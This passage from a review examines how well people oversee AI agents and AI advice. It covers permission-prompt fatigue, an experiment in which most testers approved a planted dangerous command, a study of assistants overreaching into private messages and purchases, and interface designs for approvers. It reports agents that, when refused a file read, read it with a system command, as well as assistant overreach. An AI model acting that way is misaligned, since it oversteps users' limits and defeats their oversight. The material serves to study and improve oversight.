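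Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they get worse at recognising them. According to a leading account of the effect, people also limit how long they search before deciding nothing is there. An operator who reaches that limit early may approve a long command after reading only the beginning.

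Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and diseased cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told whether their answers were right. Operators seldom get such clear feedback, but nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals. An operator who takes this as proof that the approvals were right may likewise become more reluctant to flag a rare bad request.

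When dangerous requests are rare, an operator can reasonably demand more evidence before refusing one. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and approving a dangerous request does 100 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. The operator should then refuse only when the chance of danger is above about 1%. A warning sign raises the chance to that level if it is about ten times as likely to appear in a dangerous request as in a safe one. A command to delete a folder unrelated to the task easily meets that standard, so the operator shouldn't approve it just because danger is rare. But the operator has to read the command to notice the warning sign.

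Repetition is a separate problem from rarity. Dangerous requests are equally rare for an operator who sees one among ten and another who sees 50 among 500, but the second has seen far more prompts. People respond less to a stimulus the more often they meet it, which psychologists call habituation. In an experiment described in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, a brain-imaging study, links habituation to nerve cells responding less when a stimulus is repeated.

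*When information security depends on font size* points out that habituation can also affect warnings people have never seen before, if they resemble familiar notifications. This is a particular problem for permission prompts, because a dangerous command usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless ones.

Programmers recognise these effects in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another often approved requests without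 much thought when rushing.

About three quarters also said they check requests more carefully if they involve writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so if a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the operator can recognise such a request from the command, and a command like "python3 setup.py" could write, delete or gain higher privileges without showing it.

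Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, not a significant difference. Skipping close review can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, but 21% said they often did so when the agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files.

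Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may encounter more problems, so the difference doesn't show that learning about problems makes people careless.

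### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured people's decisions. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

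Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. According to Anthropic, the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
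| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed (about 5%) and about 15% of those it blocked. Adding these six to the commands the check blocked would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116.

A likely explanation is that the commands the check missed also looked less dangerous to people. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the experiment used, so the 116 misses could come from a few that were especially hard to recognise. In practice, a person might do even worse on these, because knowing that a check had already approved a command could make them less suspicious.

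Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, and the growing run of harmless requests may have contributed. Part of it could also come from differences between testers, because those who click through quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. Anthropic doesn't explain what determined when the dangerous prompt appeared.

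The experiment shows that people accepted a great deal of wrong advice, but we would also need to know how often they refused safe commands to measure how well they distinguished wrong advice from right. If they refused 3% of safe commands, their d' would be about 0.8, meaning they had some ability to recognise danger, and their c would be about −1.5, meaning they had a very strong tendency to approve. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, their d' would be zero, meaning they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

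The 89% for the automated check has the same gap. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Those 52 were probably harder to catch than the planted commands, because they were related to something the user had wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

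There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the human failure. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make the automated check its default on several plans. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behavior, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

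Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, using a model to classify them. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% were classified as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen how to run their sessions and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ just because the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one group.

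Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people respond to one prompt in a long series, not how well an engineer examines a single change they know is important.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are likely to be safe, so the high rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single requests.

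This could be because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and usually arrives before the agent starts, when the user is still thinking about what they want. A single command may arrive after the user has turned to something else. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because it seems unsafe. The two rates therefore show that people are more willing to reject plans, but not that they are better at spotting dangerous ones. A plan also can't reveal every later command. In the invoice example, the agent copied the forbidden data only after reading the supplier's note.

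Refusing one command also restricts an agent less than rejecting its plan, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while using Codex to find a bug in a program. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the earlier refusals. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that couldn't open a file with their built-in reading tool and used an ordinary system command to read it instead. The software recorded only that the operator had refused a particular command, though the operator may have meant to stop the agent from reading passwords by any method.

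Many operators turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Some of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent run almost anything by writing a Python program to do it.

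### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could in principle avoid these problems, because people would make each decision once, before the interruptions begin. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which the assigned tasks required 11. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant tried to read private messages, buy a $25 airport lounge pass and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

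One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model approved eight of the required actions and referred the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could allow the action, have the assistant ask first, or never allow it. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

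| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a margin of error of 12 points. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

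The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, although the screen had no preselected answer. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The third group, which wrote rules, approved 26 points more overreach at the prompt (last column of the table), but this doesn't show that writing rules caused the difference. Participants in that group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Those most opposed to it could choose "never" and were then left out of the calculation, while similarly opposed participants in the other two groups received the prompt and could refuse. The people who answered prompts in the third group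 may therefore have been more willing to approve from the start.

A rough correction for selection is to count the actions that participants' rules decided, assuming participants would have refused every action their "never" rules blocked and approved every action their "allow" rules let through. This lowers their approval rate from 67% to 60% (148 out of 245) and shrinks the difference from the first group from about 26 points to 20. Selection therefore probably explains some of the higher approval rate at the prompt, but not most of it.

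The comparison of complete designs is more reliable because it counts all seven overreach actions for every participant. Yan at first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more only for the standing-rules group. Among people recruited before that change, the standing-rules group, which had only 16 people, blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. But the designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk, or given each prompt less thought for some other reason.

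The automated-review group also provides a small test of whether people are more careful when they see fewer, more relevant prompts. In this group, 7 of the 10 prompts concerned overreach, compared with 7 of 18 in the group that reviewed every request. Participants in the automated-review group approved slightly more of the overreach, even though they knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure. Removing safe requests didn't help here, though 18 prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue seen in a long coding session.

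Approving overreach was not always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but harmless. The simulated bank account and messages also weren't the participants' own. But people sometimes approved actions of a kind they had said, before the simulated day, an assistant should never take. Participants in the standing-rules group received prompts for 56 such overreach actions and approved 24 of them.

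Private information is the clearest case, because a "never" rule would have blocked the assistant from reading bank transactions and private messages without blocking anything the assigned tasks required. Ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. Another 23 chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what requests would follow, and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

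## Interface designs meant to make people examine advice

In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer and more relevant prompts still approved 46% of the overreach. Cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee that operators will examine the rest, so designers have also tried changing what operators see and in what order. A design helps people examine advice if it raises d' (discrimination) rather than only moving c (the acceptance threshold). The new experiments in this section are general advice studies, except for those on displays built for security analysts.

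### Judging before seeing the advice

Public agencies often show an official the AI's assessment first, with one button to confirm it and another to change it. RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, works this way. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). An approver who sees the AI's tick beside an access request is in much the same position. Asking people for their own judgment first should make them work through the evidence before they have an answer to copy.

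Agudo and colleagues used simulated court cases to test the effect of showing people an AI's assessment before or after they make their own judgment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their judgment before seeing the assessment. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

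On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. This difference shows how much harm the wrong advice did, not whether judging first protects people from it, because those who judged first had not yet seen the advice. When they then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right. The other group scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

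Few people adopted the wrong answer outright (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the other 76). Nearly half of each group chose "medium" probability of guilt, a compromise between the AI and the witnesses. An operator who must grant or refuse access has no middle option, and the experiment can't show how these people would have decided without one.

The second experiment had 260 participants, clearer witness statements than the first, and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI assessment. Of the people who judged first, 21.1% accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first. This difference was also not significant. The published acceptance rates cover only wrong assessments, so d' can't be calculated, but neither experiment gives any sign that judging first improved people's final discrimination. Agudo and colleagues describe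 a more favorable result from an earlier experiment on pretrial release, in which people were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

Asking operators to judge each case before they see the AI's advice adds a decision every time, which is a lot of extra work in a review of 84 permissions. But it also lets the organisation measure how often the advice corrects operators and how often it misleads them.

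### Pauses and advice on request

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of a decision. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each recommendation and instead form a general view of how good the AI is. A smooth interface may encourage this. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a lack of friction can signal that oversight is unnecessary.

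For each picture of a meal, the 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others showed the suggestion only after people clicked a button, answered on their own, or waited 30 seconds.

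The table covers the choice of ingredient. The acceptance rates for correct advice are calculated from the overall results, so they and the d' and c values are approximate.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d' | c | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 64% | 0.22 | −0.47 | 56% |
| Button, own answer first or wait | 67% | 48% | 0.49 | −0.19 | 57% |

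The extra steps made people more reluctant to accept suggestions, and probably also a little better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not improve, because they did worse on right suggestions, which mostly offset their gains on wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, they answered 27% of questions correctly, compared with 8% when the suggestion appeared immediately. People without AI answered 49% of the same questions correctly.

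With a better AI, the extra steps could lower accuracy. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 65% with the extra steps and 69% without them. An access team might still accept that loss if wrong grants do far more harm than wrong refusals.

There were no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works better than clicking a button. Participants found the systems with extra steps more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the right replacement rose from 2% to 11% with the extra steps among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among other people, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

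A 30-second wait for each decision would add 42 minutes to a review of 84 permissions and 100 minutes to a review of 200 prompts from a coding agent. Participants in the study had nothing else to do during the wait, while an operator at work could switch to another window. The AI in the study was a script that listed carbohydrate and flavor figures. People might find it harder to reject advice from a language model that gives arguments for it after the pause.

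### Explanations

Designers add explanations in the hope that people will spot faulty reasoning by the AI. An early test was *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which paid online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. One display showed the AI's answer and confidence, and others added highlighted phrases or a written argument. About 100 people used each display for each task.

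On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when the AI gave its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also gave an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. An argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the argument made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, but about five percentage points more accurate on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's errors on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less.

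The researchers also tried showing an argument for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Explanations from a language model had a similar effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In its main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight yes/no factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers produced Theta's answers by asking ChatGPT-4o to argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

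| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Without sources, an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. It mainly lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, and the small rise in d' could be sampling error.

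The explanations added almost no time, and people liked them. When the assistant's answer was right, they raised ratings of its justification from 2.6 to 5.5 out of seven. They also reduced how often people wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% of cases to 28%. Ratings rose about as much when the answer was wrong, so a product team that measured only satisfaction would judge the explanations a success.

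In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggest that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of catching a mistake. Most explanations don't help, on this view, because checking them takes as much effort as checking the original problem, so people have no more reason to check. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when the problem is hard and it makes the answer easy to verify.

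In one study, participants were given mazes with four possible exits and advice from an AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Without an explanation, they could check the AI only by solving the maze, which is quick on a 10-by-10 grid and tedious on a 50-by-50 one. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Another kind gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which takes much more work to compare with the maze.

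The researchers measured only how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and that number could fall because people became more cautious about all suggestions. But a path that crosses a wall is a reason to reject that particular suggestion, since correct paths never cross walls. An explanation that works this way should help people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

The maze explanations always exposed the error, but explanations of access recommendations don't always do so. A language model can justify a mistaken approval with a paragraph of true statements that don't support it. An operator needs as long to evaluate a claim like "The requester's colleagues hold this role" as to evaluate the request itself. If the interface highlights a line in the ticket and shows it next to the permission it is supposed to justify, the operator can check it in a few seconds.

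### Sources and visible contradictions

In the experiment with Theta, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding links to three web pages raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. People's threshold for accepting an answer hardly changed. With the links, they took about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong.

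Even so, they accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because they rarely read the sources. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases that had any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When they opened one, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.6. When they didn't, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, for a d' of about zero. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful people clicked more often. Cases with a click took about twice as long, at 2.1 minutes against 1.1.

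Some participants also treated the links themselves as a sign of quality. They said answers with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had none. This did no harm in the experiment, where the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but in access work the source might be a ticket that an attacker wrote.

People read much more of the evidence when it is already in the window. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, one click revealed each document on the same screen, and only three of the 208 participants opened none of them. Participants' d' was about 1.0 whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or neither. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed to that score. The score also can't be compared directly with the 0.15 for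 links, because the tasks were different.

Participants who read the evidence didn't always judge it well. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants thought a document was reliable because it contained statistics. An access reviewer might give a usage graph too much weight for the same reason.

The wording of the on-screen question may also matter. In early trials of the fact-checking task, people had to say whether a claim was true or false, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. To study the AI's influence, the researchers changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research" and added a time limit. People then paid more attention to the AI. Only five people took part in these trials, but the result suggests that an operator focuses on the case when asked "Should this person have this role?" and on the advice when asked "Accept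 this recommendation?"

A contradiction in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it's unclear whether a harmless one would make people reject good advice.

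Seven in ten people accepted an answer even though the explanation given with it disproved it. If a recommendation describes someone as an active user but the log contains no sign-in since March, the software should probably point out the conflict, because many operators won't notice it.

### Questions from the model and questions about its answer

Assistants increasingly ask about a user's needs before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that these questions made people check the answer less, though they might be expected to make people think harder about the request. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half got a plan immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw one plan that met all three requirements and two that each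 broke one.

Without the questions, people accepted 61% of right plans and 39% of wrong ones unchanged. When they answered questions before reading a plan, they accepted 76% and 52%. The questions barely improved their ability to tell right plans from wrong ones (d' rose from 0.56 to 0.66), but made them more inclined to accept any plan (c fell from 0 to −0.38). People who had answered questions also spent less time reading a plan, 55 seconds instead of 81. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, but didn't report more trust in the assistant.

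Part of the increase in acceptance was reasonable. The plans that followed questions matched people's stated preferences, while the other plans used randomly chosen options, which gave people more to object to. But the questions also seem to have drawn attention away from mistakes. In the smart-lock task, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then suggest a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. When the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of the plans and named the mistake in 23% of cases. For mistakes on other topics, the figures were 43% and 37%.

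An AI that asks an approver "Is this for the database migration or for routine maintenance?" could have the same effect. The approver says it is for the migration, the recommendation mentions the migration, and nobody notices that the requested access lasts three months longer than the migration.

Questions can instead prompt the operator to examine the answer, for example "What in the ticket shows that a narrower role wouldn't be enough?" Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. This use of questions is more promising, but an operator who sees the same question 80 times may start answering it out of habit.

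Asking the model to criticise itself is a weaker substitute. In a preliminary study for the Theta experiment, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then revisited them with a list of suggested follow-up messages, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, but it suggests that a second round with the same advisor can make people more confident without correcting their answers.

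### Displays for security analysts

Two studies of displays designed for security analysts report large improvements, but neither provides good evidence that a display helps analysts recognise wrong advice.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 security analysts and 12 students classify simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, using an AI's recommendation and one of four displays. The "what if" display described what would change the AI's recommendation. For example, an alert would matter less if its source address were not on a list of known threats. The combined display showed a confidence bar and let people open a written reason.

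| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| "What if" | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar and written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

These results don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so accuracy may have risen only because people followed the AI more often. The rising trust scores would fit that possibility. Rajhans calls the last measure "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score doesn't show that the trust was deserved. The study also didn't compare these displays with one that gave no explanation.

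Each person saw only four alerts with each display, for 96 decisions per display. If those decisions were independent, the gap between 71% and 82% would be less than two standard errors, so the paper's very strong reported statistical significance is hard to reconcile with so little data. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the recommendations as preliminary. The "what if" display still deserves a proper test because it names a fact the analyst can look up, though it was the slowest and most tiring of the four.

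Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report much larger effects, but from a simulation without human participants. They trained two standard models to estimate the chance that network traffic was malicious, then compared three displays by assuming a fixed rule for how an analyst would respond to each. The analyst would investigate alerts above 50% when shown only the model's label, and above 70% when shown raw confidence scores. With the proposed display, the analyst would follow its advice to investigate anything above 9.1%, which is the right cut-off if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

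With the simpler of the two models, missed attacks fell from 23,693 under the 50% rule to 2,286 under the 9.1% rule, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. The total cost fell by 83%. Almost any system would show this pattern if its cut-off were lowered this much. The display also corrects the confidence scores to match the actual rate of attacks, but this leaves the alerts in essentially the same order, so it doesn't help anyone tell attacks from harmless traffic.

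A further safety rule requires analysts to investigate any alert the model is very unsure about, which the researchers define as one the model gives a chance between 45% and 55%. At a cut-off of 9.1%, the display already recommends investigating all of those alerts, so the safety rule never changes a decision.

The simulation shows how much a badly chosen cut-off can worsen results, but it is an assumption that real analysts would wait for 70% when they see raw scores, or follow a recommendation to investigate at 10%. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the displays with 40 students and practitioners. Until then, the best security evidence on screen design comes from the small experiment on agents' requests by Hossain and colleagues.

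### Redesigning an administrator-role request

Suppose a database engineer requests an administrator role for an afternoon. The approver's screen shows "Approve, 95% confidence" and a short explanation that the engineer's job requires the role, an open ticket calls for it, and the engineer has used it before. The approver could check these claims by opening three other systems, but probably won't.

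A better screen would begin with the question "Should this engineer have this role this afternoon?" and show each claim next to the record that could disprove it.

| The AI's claim | Record on the same screen | What the approver can see |
|---|---|---|
| The job requires the role | Current job and team, with the date of the last change | The engineer left the database team six weeks ago |
| The ticket calls for the role | The ticket's own words, its author and when it was opened | The engineer opened it ten minutes before the request, and it describes a slow report that a read-only role would be enough to investigate |
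| The engineer has used the role before | Each past use and what it changed | The last use was 14 months ago |

The approver could then refuse, ask the engineer a question, or grant the read-only role for two hours. A fixed rule, rather than the language model, would mark obvious conflicts such as the change of team.

Putting the records on the same screen has the strongest support. Participants in the fact-checking experiment opened documents that were one click away, but most of Theta's users ignored links. The fuller screen that Hossain and colleagues tested reduced unsafe approvals much more than safe ones. Pairing each claim with a record follows the logic of the maze experiments, because the approver has to compare two short pieces of text instead of investigating the whole request. But job histories and tickets are messier than mazes, and it is an inference that the benefit would carry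 over.

Some evidence also supports leaving out the AI's explanatory paragraph. When Theta's answers already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 73% to 80% and of wrong ones from 68% to 77%. The explanation mostly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, so the paragraph would make approvers more willing to grant the role without helping them judge the request. For an administrator role, where a wrong grant can do great harm, it makes sense to leave the paragraph out or show it only when the approver clicks a button.

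The rest is more speculative. The wording of the question is based on a handful of trial sessions. Marking conflicts is reasonable because people fail to notice contradictions, but approvers might start to treat an unmarked row as proof that someone has checked it. The screen could also hide the AI's verdict until the approver has made a provisional choice. The evidence that this improves final decisions is mixed, so the better reason to do it is to measure how much the AI influences approvers.

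The extra reading adds little time for rare, powerful roles. The fuller screen for agents' requests added about 17 seconds to each decision. At that rate, 20 administrator requests a week would take less than six extra minutes, while 84 routine permissions would add about 24 minutes to a review.

The redesigned screen would be best at catching access that is no longer needed or is broader than the task requires. It would be much less useful against an attacker who has taken over the account of an engineer still on the database team, because the engineer's job and past use would both fit the request, and the attacker could write a convincing ticket. To catch the attacker, the approver would need to check a record that the requester can't create, such as a maintenance schedule that another team keeps, or call the engineer's manager.

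## Choosing which cases get advice and who decides them

The redesigned screen still shows a recommendation with every request and leaves the decision to one person. Organisations can instead hold back advice that is unlikely to help, or bring in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI. They can also plant test cases to check whether operators are still paying attention. The new experiments on these arrangements used tasks such as choosing investments or finding letters on a screen, and none involved access decisions.

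### Advice only when it should help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that waits for a person's answer before deciding whether to show advice. People estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. An algorithm made its own estimate from a description of the defendant. A separate advising rule then used the case and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer than the person's to what happened. If so, the person saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer; otherwise, their first answer stood.

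The researchers trained the rule on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. The algorithm had been more accurate than the person in about a third of them. The researchers then had 1,096 people judge 50 defendants each, in five groups that differed in when they saw the algorithm's estimate.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted it exactly | Safe defendants rated high risk | Risky defendants rated low risk |
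|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the rule expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% for a defendant who keeps to the terms scores 0.91. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because the researchers used the known outcomes to decide when to show the estimate.

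People scored higher with the trained rule than with constant advice, although they saw the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases. They were also better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, with a d' of about 0.71 compared with 0.51 for constant advice. But they were more reluctant to call defendants high risk. With "high risk" as the positive response, c was 0.39, compared with 0.05 for constant advice.

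If "high risk" stands for refusing access, the rule reduced wrong refusals (false alarms) and increased wrong grants (misses). About a third of the defendants broke their release terms. At that rate, the rule would prevent about 102 false alarms per 1,000 cases but add 31 misses. That is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. These figures depend on the researchers' cut-off, which counted estimates above 30% as high risk. A security team could use a lower cut-off or train the rule to give more weight to misses.

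The training data is a harder problem for access work. Noti and Chen knew what each defendant went on to do, but an organisation usually has only its reviewers' past decisions. A rule trained on those would predict when the AI agrees with reviewers rather than when it is right. Operators might also take a lack of advice as approval of their own answer, even though Noti and Chen's rule chose correctly between advising and staying silent only 74% of the time.

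### Withholding advice at random

People who saw the algorithm's estimate on randomly chosen cases adopted it more than twice as often as people who always saw it, but scored slightly lower. Within the random group, those who received advice less often also followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether the effect depends on how expert people feel. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and never learned which answers were right. One group got advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, but saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, which the researchers had picked at random.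 Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

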